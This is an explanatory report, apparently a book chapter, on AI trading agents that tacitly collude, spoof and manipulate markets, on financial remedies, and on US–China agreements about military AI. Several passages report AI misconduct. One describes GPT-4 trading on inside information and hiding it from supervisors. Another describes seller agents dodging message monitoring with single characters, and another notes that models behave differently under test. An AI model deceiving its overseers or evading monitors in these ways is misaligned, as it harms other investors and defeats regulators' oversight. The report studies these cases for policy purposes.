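Early in training, aggressive orders earn the most because the opponent is trading at random. Both programs therefore become aggressive, which reduces their profits and lowers their estimates of what aggressive orders earn. By occasionally trying random orders, they then learn that cautious orders earn more after a moderate price movement. Both begin to trade cautiously, which keeps price movements moderate. After a large price movement, however, their estimates still favor aggressive orders. If one program suddenly trades aggressively, the price moves sharply and both respond with aggressive orders, much as in a price war.

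Dou and colleagues confirmed this by forcing one trained program to trade aggressively for a single round. It made more money in that round, but in the next round both programs traded aggressively and lost money. When the researchers removed the last price from the programs' tables, so neither could react to it, the index fell to zero.

Heavy noise trading hides what the other speculator is doing, so this kind of punishment cannot work. The programs still earn more than the competitive level because of a bias in how they learn. Suppose an aggressive order loses a lot of money because noise traders happened to buy at the same time. The program gives that order a low estimate and rarely tries it again, so the estimate stays too low. A lucky gain has no such lasting effect, because the program keeps using the order until the estimate falls to a realistic level. Because noise affects large orders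 most, both programs end up trading too cautiously, and each profits from the other's mistake. Dou and colleagues call the punishment mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the learning bias "artificial stupidity".

| | Punishment | Learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| **When it arises** | Little noise and many investors who ignore news | Heavy noise, or few investors who ignore news |
| **Response to an aggressive rival** | Both trade aggressively in the next round | None |
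| **Effect of more noise** | Less collusion | More collusion |
| **Effect of valuing future profits more** | More collusion | Almost none |

Under both mechanisms, speculators trade less on what they know, so prices reflect less of the available information and stray further from what assets are worth. Markets also become less liquid, meaning an order of a given size moves the price more.

The experiment probably overstates how easily this would happen in a real market. Training took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds, which at one round per second would take between eight months and almost 1,600 years. Firms can train programs much faster in simulated markets, but a firm that does so alone can't train against its competitors' programs.

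Learning bias may also disappear under competition. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2023), in an earlier draft, note that the bias depends on speculators using similarly naive algorithms. A firm that corrected it could trade more aggressively and take profit from its rivals, who would not retaliate. Hedge funds have a strong incentive to look for such an improvement. Where rivals do punish aggression, a better algorithm helps less, because it would also learn that aggression starts a price war.

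### Is this collusion?

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the idea that trading programs collude. He counts 322 uses of "collusion" and related words in the Wharton paper's 44 pages. He writes that colluding means having a secret agreement, yet the paper describes programs that have no agreement, communication or intent. He asks how there can be wrongdoing without intent.

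Brown has a point about the word. Dou and colleagues themselves say that competition law looks for communication or shared intent, so it would mostly not reach these programs. Human managers also sometimes avoid cutting prices because they expect competitors to respond, and nobody thinks they are conspiring. But common behaviour can still do harm, and the investors on the other side lose the same amount whatever anyone calls it and whether or not anyone intends it.

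His criticism is stronger against learning bias than against punishment. "Collusion" is a reasonable description when one program's profits depend on its ability to react to the other's aggression, but when neither program reacts and both are too cautious, their behavior looks more like a shared mistake. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that some economists would not count this second case as collusion.

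*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) presents a test of whether agents' high profits come from fear of punishment. The test copies a running market, forces one agent in the copy to cheat for one round, and compares how its rival behaves in the copy and the original. If the rival behaves the same in both, the high profits do not come from fear of punishment.

Q-learning programs passed this test for collusion when they set prices for products. When one program cut its price, its rival cut by 1.3 times as much, and the program that cheated lost money. In the main trading test, the programs again earned well above the competitive level, but the rival never reacted and cheating was profitable. Even programs that counted only the current round's profit traded too cautiously, although punishment in later rounds could not deter them. With less noise, the rival did react, but too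 weakly to make cheating unprofitable.

These results support Brown's view of the trading programs that Tran and Yu tested, but they do not refute Dou and colleagues, because the test market has no investors who ignore news and they predict only learning bias in such a market. It is unclear how often real markets have the conditions that punishment requires.

### What language models learn from trading

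Tran and Yu also trained small language models by reinforcement learning. In one market, copies of the model Qwen3-0.6B earned about 15% more than competitive traders would, slightly above the 12.5% gain of a perfect cartel. But the model had only learned to order the exact number it was given for the asset's value. Its orders did not respond to its rival's and were the same when it traded alone.

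What a model learned about setting prices depended on its training partner:

| Training partner | What the model learned | Response to a price cut |
|---|---|---|
| **A copy of itself** | Add a fixed amount to its costs, which kept profits near the competitive level | Little or none |
| **A rival that copies its last price** | Keep prices high | None |
| **A rival that cheats by undercutting** | Keep prices high and match price cuts | A full match, enough to make a 10% cut unprofitable in four of nine training runs |

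Two copies trained in the second way earn the same high profits as two trained in the third way, so a regulator looking only at prices or profits couldn't tell the pairs apart. But an aggressive competitor could undercut copies trained in the second way without them responding.

None of the models learned on its own to start a costly price war, even where one would have been profitable, because they rarely tried one during training. This is somewhat reassuring about small models but less so about large ones, which may arrive at such a strategy without first trying it by chance. Without special training, only one of the nine language models that Tran and Yu tested, GPT-5.2, punished price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. In trading, the newer GPT-5.5 placed orders of about the competitive size. Most of the models that wrote about price wars never started one,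 so their writing was a poor guide to their behavior.

### Profiting from trend followers

A more sophisticated program can look several steps ahead. In follow-up research described in Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), Dou, Goldstein and Ji give AI speculators explicit planning modules and add trend followers, who buy because a price is rising and sell because it is falling.

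Suppose a share is worth $100. If the speculators all buy at once, they may push the price to $110, paying $105 on average. Trend followers see the price rising and buy too, driving it to $130. The speculators then sell together, and if they get $120 on average, they make $15 a share. The trend followers are left with shares worth far less than they paid. Speculators can also do the reverse, pushing a price too low and buying back before it recovers.

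Such coordination is harder to sustain than ordinary collusion, according to *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026). Once a bubble is large, each speculator wants to sell before the others do. If one cheats so early that no large bubble forms, the others have few ways to punish it. In simulations, the programs still learned to coordinate without communicating when trend following was strong, and their trading made prices much less stable.

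These programs resemble ruthless AI more closely than cautious trading programs do, because they profit by luring other investors into bad trades. People who planned the same thing together could be prosecuted for market manipulation. The programs did it without being instructed to mislead anyone, by maximising profit over a long enough period in a market with gullible investors.

The result depends on those investors continuing to follow trends after losing money this way, but real investors may learn or run out of money. The programs may also be limited in what they can do against skilled opponents. Goldstein (2026), in a presentation for a European Central Bank forum, said early theoretical work suggests that humans may keep an advantage over AI traders in many cases.

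### Why less competition is not a general cure

The speed race and tacit collusion need opposite remedies. Firms in the speed race spend too much trying to beat each other, while firms whose trading programs tacitly collude compete too little, and other investors would be better off if those programs traded more aggressively.

Market makers can have the same problem. HEC Paris's *AI trading algorithms can make markets less competitive* describes AI market makers that learned to protect themselves from better-informed traders but stopped cutting their prices too early, leaving them well above a competitive dealer's break-even level. They might have needed billions of trades to learn to compete properly.

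Some measures that make races safer in the race models may make collusion among trading firms easier. Reducing the number of racers generally makes a dangerous race safer, but in Dou and colleagues' simulations, fewer speculators generally meant more collusion. Openness can help rivals see that others are holding back, but when prices reveal more about each firm's trading, it is also easier to punish a firm that competes. Even an agreement to slow down the use of AI in trading could give firms a chance to collude.

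More competition would solve only part of the problem. Additional firms would make tacit collusion harder, but they would also leave each firm with a smaller share of the profit from an idea and a stronger reason to cut corners. Investors benefit when firms compete to offer better prices, but not when they compete to mislead other traders or to trade on outdated offers before they can be canceled. Rules can try to make these practices less profitable without protecting firms from price competition.

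### What trading firms have deployed

Trading firms use a lot of AI but seem to let little of it trade autonomously. Lyudvig (2026) reports in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* that nearly half of surveyed firms have generative AI in production. Such figures need care because, as Alexander and Xiao (2026) warn in *An agentic bank?*, banks have no clear definition of AI adoption and no good way to measure its return.

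Much of trading firms' known use of AI is in research. According to the CFA Institute, the hedge fund company Man Group confirmed in mid-2025 that it was using AlphaGPT, a system that generates trading ideas, writes the code for them and tests them on past data. This automates the search for profitable strategies without necessarily letting the system trade. Dou and colleagues note that US regulators have also approved the use of reinforcement learning in trading itself, in an order type on the Nasdaq exchange.

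Human traders don't expect agents to replace them soon, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*), but they have an obvious interest in saying so. Some of their bosses are considering it. *AI could shrink trader roles* quotes one who wondered whether to replace ten traders with eight agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager. Cryptocurrency markets may adopt agents sooner. In *Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026), the head of the analytics company Nansen predicts that trading through agents will be normal by 2028, though his company could benefit if investors believe him.

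Firms may also overestimate what they would gain. InvestmentNews's *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* describes a JPMorgan test of eight agents that moved money between investments. On roughly two decades of past data, all eight beat a standard mix of shares and bonds after adjusting for risk, and the best added 0.7 percentage points a year. But the agents used language models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which may have learned from their training data how markets moved in those years.

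*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that hindsight is a serious problem in tests of AI trading agents. In one study, the risk-adjusted returns of language-model trading agents fell by 51% to 62% when they were tested on periods after their training data ended. In another, all six of the 2026 models tested showed signs of hindsight when they saw a date. A fund that fears a rival's impressive test results may therefore be reacting to profits that the rival's AI wouldn't make in real trading.

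Some language-model agents already trade with real money, but outsiders know little about how they make their profits. Goldstein says that researchers lack the data to study AI trading in real markets, which is why most of the evidence on collusion comes from simulations. Ren and colleagues found no study that recorded enough to reconstruct even one of an agent's decisions. An agent's own explanation may not match the real reason for the trade. A client or regulator who sees only good returns may therefore be unable to tell a skilful agent from a ruthless one.

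The Bank of England told Parliament in April that firms' use of advanced AI did not yet pose a risk to the financial system as a whole, but that the risk could grow rapidly given their plans to use more of it (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). The Bank is using simulations to study when AI traders might all buy or sell together and make a crisis worse. That work may also explore how to build public goals into the agents' objectives, so that they no longer pursue profit alone.

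## Financial rules that lower the reward for ruthless AI

Financial regulators set the terms on which trading firms compete, so they can remove some of the rewards that a ruthless agent might win, make misconduct cost more than it earns, and limit the damage when an agent goes wrong. The first two measures can change which agent a fund prefers to use, while the third mainly protects everyone else.

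### Auctions that make speed almost worthless

Traders can profit from being a microsecond faster because most exchanges process orders one at a time. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange instead collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and executes them together at the single price where supply meets demand. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed this in their 2015 paper on the speed race.

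Suppose a market maker is still offering 1,000 shares at $100.01 when news raises their value to $100.05. Whoever accepts the offer first makes $40. If a firm that is one microsecond faster than the market maker gets 10,000 such chances a year, that microsecond is worth $400,000 a year on a continuous exchange. With an auction every tenth of a second, the market maker nearly always has time to cancel. The faster firm benefits only if the news arrives in the one microsecond when it can still submit an order but the market maker can no longer cancel. This happens one time in 100,000, so the firm's advantage is worth $4 a year. The advantage is worth even less if several fast firms want the shares, because they have to outbid each other, which pushes the price towards $100.05.

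Batch auctions also reduce the disadvantage of taking precautions. A check that takes 100 microseconds would make a firm lose most races on a continuous exchange, but it would matter only one time in 1,000 in auctions held every tenth of a second. That interval is still far too short for a person to approve an order.

Batch auctions do less to prevent dishonesty and nothing to prevent tacit collusion. Traders cannot see new orders until the auction is over, so an agent gains nothing by placing and cancelling an order within one interval, but an unfilled order could still mislead bidders in the next auction. In the simulations by Dou and colleagues, the market maker combined each round's orders and set one price for all of them, much like a batch auction, and the trading programs still learned to collude.

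Few exchanges have tried batch auctions as their main way of trading. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders every five seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. The switch came during the pandemic crash, which makes it hard to compare trading costs before and after.

Speed bumps are more common. The American exchange IEX delays orders by 350 microseconds, partly by sending them through a long coil of optical fibre. The delay also applies to cancellations, so it gives a market maker no head start over a sniper. It mainly protects orders whose prices IEX updates automatically, because the exchange can reprice them while a sniper's order is still delayed.

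An asymmetric speed bump delays only orders that accept an existing offer, giving the market maker time to cancel that offer. The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced one in 2015, with a delay of one to three milliseconds. Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf concluded in *The Value of a Millisecond* that it raised trading costs on other exchanges, while Bank of Canada researchers found no effect on costs across the whole market. With an asymmetric speed bump, market makers can also advertise prices and then withdraw them when somebody tries to trade.

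Exchanges have little reason to end the speed race themselves, since they sell the fast connections and data feeds that firms need to compete in it. And if only one exchange adopts auctions, snipers can keep trading at the others. A regulator could solve this by requiring auctions at every exchange it licenses, but that would impose an almost untested design on an entire market.

### Proving intent when nobody intended the offence

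The hedge fund's agent described at the start misled other traders by placing large orders and immediately cancelling them, which is known as spoofing. US law has explicitly banned spoofing in futures markets since 2010, but the offence requires that the trader meant to cancel the orders before anyone accepted them. In 2015 a jury convicted Michael Coscia in the first criminal trial under this ban. The programmer he had hired testified that Coscia had asked for decoy orders. If an agent learns to spoof on its own while pursuing profit, there is no such request to use as evidence of intent.

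European and British law makes it easier to act against orders that give a misleading impression of supply or demand, because regulators do not have to prove that anyone meant to mislead. Regulators still have to distinguish these orders from honest ones, which is difficult because market makers cancel most of their orders for legitimate reasons.

Intent is also easier to establish when managers know what their agent does. A manager who sees an agent spoof in tests and deploys it anyway has chosen to spoof, and the test records will show it. But a law that punishes managers only for what they knew gives them a reason not to test, so it works best alongside a duty to test and keep the results.

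Insider dealing is easier to prove in one respect, because a firm's records can show whether an agent had confidential information when it traded. But the agent's own account of the trade may be unreliable. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo et al., 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 traded on inside information and hid this from its supervisors. Both became more common under pressure.

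### Do AI traders respond to oversight?

Agrawal and colleagues studied oversight in a simulated metals market in which language models played five sellers and five buyers. Each lot of metal cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, and the researchers took $90 as the competitive price. In each of 30 rounds, traders named their prices and could trade at most one lot each. Sellers could also message one another.

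In some sessions, the sellers' instructions warned that the exchange was monitoring their messages and would revoke the licence of anyone who colluded. Another model scored the messages, and once it gave the highest score for collusion, sellers could send only five characters at a time. In other sessions, a message from the chief executive threatened to decommission any agent that did not keep healthy profit margins.

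| Condition | Average price | Sellers' total profit | Lots sold (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Messages allowed, no oversight or urgency** | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| **No messages** | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| **Oversight** | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| **Urgency** | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| **Oversight and urgency** | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

The last column is total profit divided by the average profit per lot. At most 150 lots could change hands.

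Oversight lowered the price by more than $4. Most of that drop may have come from the loss of the message channel rather than the threat of punishment, because the overseer's penalty nearly removed the channel, and removing it alone lowered the price by almost $3. Some sellers still tried to coordinate with single characters, such as a downward arrow.

Once the chief executive had applied pressure, oversight made almost no difference to the price. But the chief executive's message also told sellers that management was tracking the average price of their completed trades, which gave them a reason to hold out for high prices even without colluding. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an owner's targets can override a regulator's warning than that urgency makes agents collude.

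Colluding sellers often earned less because high prices reduced their sales. The uncertainty ranges for the profit figures overlap, so this may be partly luck. Buyers were worse off either way, and so was the market as a whole, because each lot sold created $20 of value and urgency cut sales by almost half.

In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), penalties reduced collusion between AI models more than a written ban did. Two language models ran companies that repeatedly chose how much of several products to make, with prices falling as output rose. Models in such markets can learn to specialise in different products so that neither faces much competition. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without any rules, and a ban written into the prompt brought no reliable improvement. Severe collusion fell to 5.6% (5 of 90 runs) under a published rulebook that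 set out penalties and how a company could return to good standing. Software applied the rulebook automatically, using public market outcomes as evidence, and kept a permanent log.

This system bases penalties on outcomes, so nobody has to prove intent. But the researchers also measured its success mainly by market patterns, so agents that found a less visible way to collude might have escaped both the penalties and the researchers' notice.

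Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, compared a warning with two stronger measures. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. On the index below, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the price that a monopolist would charge:

| Measure | Index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| **Warning in the prompt** | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
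| **Damages that grow with overcharging** | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| **A third seller with random prices** | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The agents did not know about the damages and saw only that high prices earned them less. By the last 50 rounds, the damages took less than 5% of their gross profit on average. The ranking is tentative because it comes from only seven runs of one model. The formula also requires the competitive price, which the experimenter could calculate exactly but a real regulator would have to estimate. Without any regulation, a different prompt, which mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales, brought the index down to −0.17, so a regulator that never sees a firm's prompts may be missing the easiest remedy.

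Garra took the idea from a 2005 model by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which a fixed fine does not change the price a cartel eventually settles on, while damages lower it. This is because a one-in-three chance of paying a fixed $10 million fine, for example, deters only schemes that earn less than about $3.3 million. At the same odds, damages of more than three times the gain would make a scheme of any size unprofitable on average.

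### Making managers pay

A fine on the firm may not deter the person who chose the agent. Suppose a manager expects an extra $1 million bonus from using a ruthless agent, and a regulator has a 10% chance of discovering the misconduct. If the firm pays the fine and the manager keeps the bonus, the manager has little reason to refuse the agent. For the manager to refuse, discovery would have to cost them personally more than $10 million in fines, repaid bonuses and lost future earnings.

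In the firms that British financial regulators supervise, named senior managers are responsible for particular areas of the business. If a firm breaks the rules in one of these areas, regulators can fine or ban the manager in charge for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. According to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in 2024 that heads of trading would be held responsible if anything went wrong with AI. He also said that AI agents might collude in ways that evade detection. The law firm Burges Salmon (2026) quotes a similar statement by the head of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British markets, that "accountability for regulated activities and outcomes must remain clear".

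What counts as a reasonable step is less clear when nobody can predict what an agent will learn. In a June speech, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said of existing regulation that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She thought it unrealistic to expect a person to oversee every action an agent takes, and suggested that firms might need more sophisticated systems of accountability. One possibility is to hold managers responsible for the choices they do control: the agent's goal, the information it receives, the limits on its trades, and how they reward the staff who run it.

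### Tests, circuit breakers and kill switches

Since 2018, EU rules have required firms to test trading algorithms outside the live market before using them. Firms must also have a kill switch that cancels all their outstanding orders at once. Exchanges must require their members to certify that they have tested their algorithms to avoid causing disorderly trading.

These rules suit accidents like Knight Capital's in 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls, but its trading loss was far larger, so firms already have their own reasons to prevent such accidents. They have much less reason to look for an agent that quietly overcharges other investors. A test for disorder could easily miss such an agent, because tacit collusion can produce an orderly market.

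Circuit breakers stop trading for everyone when prices move too far. In the United States, a 7% or 13% fall in the S&P 500 share index pauses trading for 15 minutes, except near the end of the day, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. This gives people time to find out whether a fall reflects real news or a faulty program. But traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it starts. China introduced circuit breakers in January 2016 and suspended them within a week, after they closed the market early on two days. AI agents that plan ahead might anticipate a halt better than people did.

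Breeden raised the possibility of similar measures for AI that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty models caused a collapse. Deciding which traders to stop would be hard. A kill switch that stops an agent halfway through a trade may leave the agent's owner with a large unprotected position, and stopping many market makers at once would remove the buyers that a falling market needs. A halt lowers the reward for ruthlessness only if it interrupts a profitable scheme, so an agent that had already sold at the top of a bubble would keep its profit.

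### Certifying agents before they trade

A regulator could require an independent examiner to approve an AI agent before it makes market decisions. If every firm has to wait for approval, no firm falls behind by testing carefully. This requirement could reduce the pressure to deploy quickly, as an agreement among the firms would, without requiring them to trust each other.

A single examination may not be enough, because newer AI systems keep adapting after approval. In *The Agentic Regulator*, Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) criticise existing checks for assuming that a model stays the same. They propose continuous supervision in four layers: controls beside each model that act within milliseconds, checks by the firm, monitoring agents run by regulators, and independent audits. The regulators' agents would combine anonymised data from many firms to look for collusion that could not be detected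 from any one firm's records.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Language models could keep prices high when they saw a detailed record of recent rounds, including their rival's prices, and set one price each round. When they instead saw a summary of past results and chose a range of prices to use over the next 25 or 50 rounds, competition between two of them drove prices down. What an agent sees, how often it acts and which competitors it meets all affect its behaviour, so approving its model and prompt is not enough. An examiner should test agents in groups, and test them again whenever a firm changes their setup.

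Rare misconduct is difficult to catch this way. If an agent misbehaves once in every 10,000 decisions, an examiner needs to observe about 30,000 decisions to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Breeden also noted that some models behave differently in tests than in real use. Tran and Yu copied a running market and forced one agent to cheat. Their method could help examiners find collusion that depends on punishment, but examiners would need access to the agents themselves.

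### Where regulators stood in 2026

The Bank of England became more concerned about AI over the course of a year. Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* reported that Hall told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets. Seers (2026) described Breeden's June speech as a possible change of approach, since the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. On 12 November, Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) reported Hall's warning that autonomous agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers.

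Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) noted that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control AI agents, alone or in groups. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) adds that the committee thought firms still made limited use of agents in the most important financial functions, but wanted safeguards to increase as firms gave agents more authority. In an October survey of financial firms, 46% used agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% used agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% used ones with broad autonomy. These figures cover all kinds of financial work, so they do not show how many agents trade.

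The EU already has testing rules for algorithms, and its general AI law classes credit scoring, but not trading, as high-risk. American regulators have been more reluctant to write special rules. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew a proposal on conflicts of interest when brokers and advisers use predictive technology with investors. That December, Kurshan and colleagues wrote that the main US agencies were still planning and discussing their approach to AI. Older laws on fraud and manipulation still apply, but they raise difficulties over intent. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators and central banks, has published 12 practices for responsible AI use, but it cannot fine firms that ignore them.

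### Offshore funds and identical models

Many hedge funds are legally based in places such as the Cayman Islands, but a fund that trades London shares still needs access to a London market. Regulators can often reach it through the firms that provide this access. In the Bank of England speech *Frenemies at the gates*, Jackson explains that many firms trading their own capital rely on banks to execute and settle some of their trades, and sometimes to finance them. A regulator could require those banks to refuse clients whose AI agents lack basic controls. US rules already require brokers to check clients' orders before passing them to an exchange.

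Financial rules work less well when traders can avoid regulated markets. Cryptocurrency exchanges can operate from countries with weak supervision, and some trading on them involves no bank or broker. A strict rule in London or New York could push the least scrupulous agents towards such markets. The rule would still protect investors, but only those who stay in regulated markets.

A different problem arises when many firms run the same model. Suppose that ten funds use different agents, each with an independent 1% chance of mistaking a false report for real news and selling everything. The chance that at least five of them sell together is about one in 40 million. If all ten use the same agent and see the same report, the chance is one in 100. For real agents, the chance is somewhere in between, because different developers train their models on much of the same data.

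Fines for misconduct would not prevent this kind of herding, because it can happen without any firm behaving ruthlessly. The Bank of England is developing simulations with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank, intended to show which features of an agent's design cause it. Human managers also copy one another. The Bank of England reports that hedge funds with similar strategies have borrowed heavily in government bond markets, and that their selling contributed to a rise in French borrowing costs. Certification could make herding worse if only a few models passed and every firm bought one of them.

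Using a variety of models might reduce herding, but it does not necessarily prevent collusion. In the metals market, a mixed group of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers earned slightly more than groups using only one of the models, although the mixed group's average price was just below the competitive level. Limiting how much each fund can borrow would help whichever models the funds use, because a fund with less debt is less likely to have to sell in a crisis.

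### What states lack

Regulators can use these tools because trading firms depend on institutions that regulators already control. A firm needs access to licensed exchanges, which record the time, price and size of every order, and it operates in countries where an authority can fine it or shut it down. A fund that suspects a rival of spoofing can report the rival instead of having to copy it or lose money. If the regulator reliably punishes the rival, restraint becomes the better choice for both funds, as it did in the prisoner's dilemma with a reliable fine.

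Defence ministries face no equivalent of these financial rules. A ministry does not need a licence to remove the human approval step from a drone's software, no shared record shows that it has done so, and no authority can fine a great power. Its rival can retaliate, but that may start the conflict both wanted to avoid.

The advantage has limits even in finance. A record of orders shows what an agent did but not why, and Business Quarter reports that firms still need ways to establish which system started a transaction, for whom, and with what authority. Regulators' powers also stop at national borders, so governments that fear losing their financial industries to more permissive countries have a reason to compete by relaxing their own rules.

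## Agreements between states on military AI

States that want limits on military AI have to negotiate them and enforce them on each other. The terms an agreement needs depend on why the states are racing. If they race only out of fear, each needs good evidence that the other is holding back. If each would gain by cheating, each must also expect the other to notice and respond.

### How an agreement can weaken a race

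In the trust game where a state that held back alone would be conquered, a state had to be about 90% sure that its rival would hold back before it did so itself. Signing an agreement does little to create that much confidence, because a state that planned to cheat would also sign.

Verification can replace some of the missing trust. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back, and q the probability that a state discovers its rival's racing early enough to start racing itself. Discovery then turns a loss of 70 into the payoff of 1 for mutual racing. Mutual restraint is still worth 10 and racing alone 2, so holding back is the better choice when

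10p + (1 − p)(q − 70(1 − q)) > 2p + (1 − p), which gives p > 71(1 − q)/(8 + 71(1 − q)).

| Chance of discovering cheating in time | How sure a state must be that its rival will hold back |
|---|---|
| **0%** | 90% |
| **50%** | 82% |
| **90%** | 47% |
| **99%** | 8% |

A 50% chance of discovering a violation barely helps, while near-certain discovery lets two governments that deeply distrust each other both hold back. The violation also has to be discovered early, such as when a secret missile factory is still under construction. Finding altered software after an attack is too late.

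In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement works only if the response to cheating outweighs the gain from it, and a state that expects to win a war outright may not fear any response. The obvious response, retaliating in kind, is also a poor one, because an army that drops its own approval step to punish its enemy's unapproved strikes gives up the restraint that the agreement was supposed to protect.

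### What the United States and China have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as Lonergan quotes it. Neither government gave up much by agreeing, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision. The agreement covered only the decision itself, so an AI system could still warn leaders of an incoming attack or recommend targets.

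Xi visited the White House in September 2026. Shortly before the visit, US officials proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aim as moving from "opaque to more transparency". In its summary of the summit, the US government announced a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general.) The Chinese government said in its own summary that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent misuse, and that "AI must be kept under human control".

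In the passages Lonergan quotes, the American summary is more specific about procedures, while the Chinese one states a broader principle without specifying which people should control AI or which of its actions they should control. Lonergan also notes that China sees AI partly as a danger to the regime and the Communist Party, so the two governments may disagree about which incidents to report.

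Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes what Bessent told an American television channel the next day. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later he said that both sides agreed that nobody should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. These versions have very different consequences:

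| | Nuclear launch | A general orders an offensive and drones choose the targets | One drone on patrol fires alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **November 2024 statement** | A person must decide | Not covered | Not covered |
| **November 2026, "any military decisions"** | A person must take part | A person must take part in choosing each target | A person must take part |
| **November 2026, "major" operations only** | A person must take part | Allowed, because a person launched the offensive | Probably allowed |

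Under the narrower version, both countries could build the same autonomous drones they would have built without it. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", since an officer who has a few seconds to approve a machine's choice is still involved in it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work.

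The wider rivalry continued after the understanding. In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, and Bessent argued that American laboratories needed to stay ahead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. He insisted that this competition would not affect the agreement. That could be true of nuclear weapons, where both sides want human control for their own reasons. It is less convincing for drones, because an approval step becomes a greater disadvantage as the two sides compete harder. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

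### Why these are not arms control

Lonergan classes the September arrangements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, so that an accident or misunderstanding is less likely to start a war. She argues against judging them as arms control. They don't restrain either country's development of AI or change the balance of power between the two, and they include no verification or enforcement.

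Suppose a Chinese patrol drone loses contact with its operators and flies straight at an American destroyer. The captain shoots it down, and officials in Washington have to guess whether Beijing ordered an attack. A message from Beijing within minutes, saying that the drone malfunctioned and that others of its type are returning to base, could prevent retaliation. The Americans can also watch whether the other drones turn back. Without a visible step like this, the message is less credible, because a government that had ordered the attack might send the same words to gain time.

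The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1972 agreed on rules to stop their warships harassing each other at sea. Neither step reduced the number of weapons. Direct lines of communication help only if both sides are willing to use them. In February 2023, China declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the two countries' defence ministers after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory.

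Such measures suit a trust game but do little about a prisoner's dilemma. They may also lead to something like the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues found in safety research, since a government that expects to explain accidents away may deploy less reliable weapons. The lower risk of nuclear war seems to far outweigh this drawback.

Yang reports that Robin Geiss of the UN's disarmament research institute proposed that the United States and China agree not to cross certain critical technical thresholds in military AI, which scientists would define. This proposal is closer to arms control. It would limit what each side builds, so each would want to know whether the other had secretly crossed a threshold.

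### The Geneva talks

Most other governments negotiate through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. If each state independently had a 1% chance of objecting, they would agree on about 28% of proposals.

A group of government experts met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 and agreed on 4 September 2026 on "elements" for possible rules on autonomous weapons. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript of a meeting the following week, includes the chairman's summary. The elements describe which weapons the rules would cover, confirm that the laws of war apply to those weapons, and require human judgment and control. They also deal with reducing risks and holding people responsible.

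Even the description was an achievement, because states cannot accuse each other of cheating until they agree on what cheating is. According to a second United Nations transcript, the chairman explained that whether a weapon falls under the description depends on what it can do, regardless of what its makers intended. He also explained how specific a human choice has to be. Officers who pick out a particular formation, such as six trucks on a certain road, have chosen the target, but a drone sent to attack trucks in general falls under the description because it selects which ones to attack.

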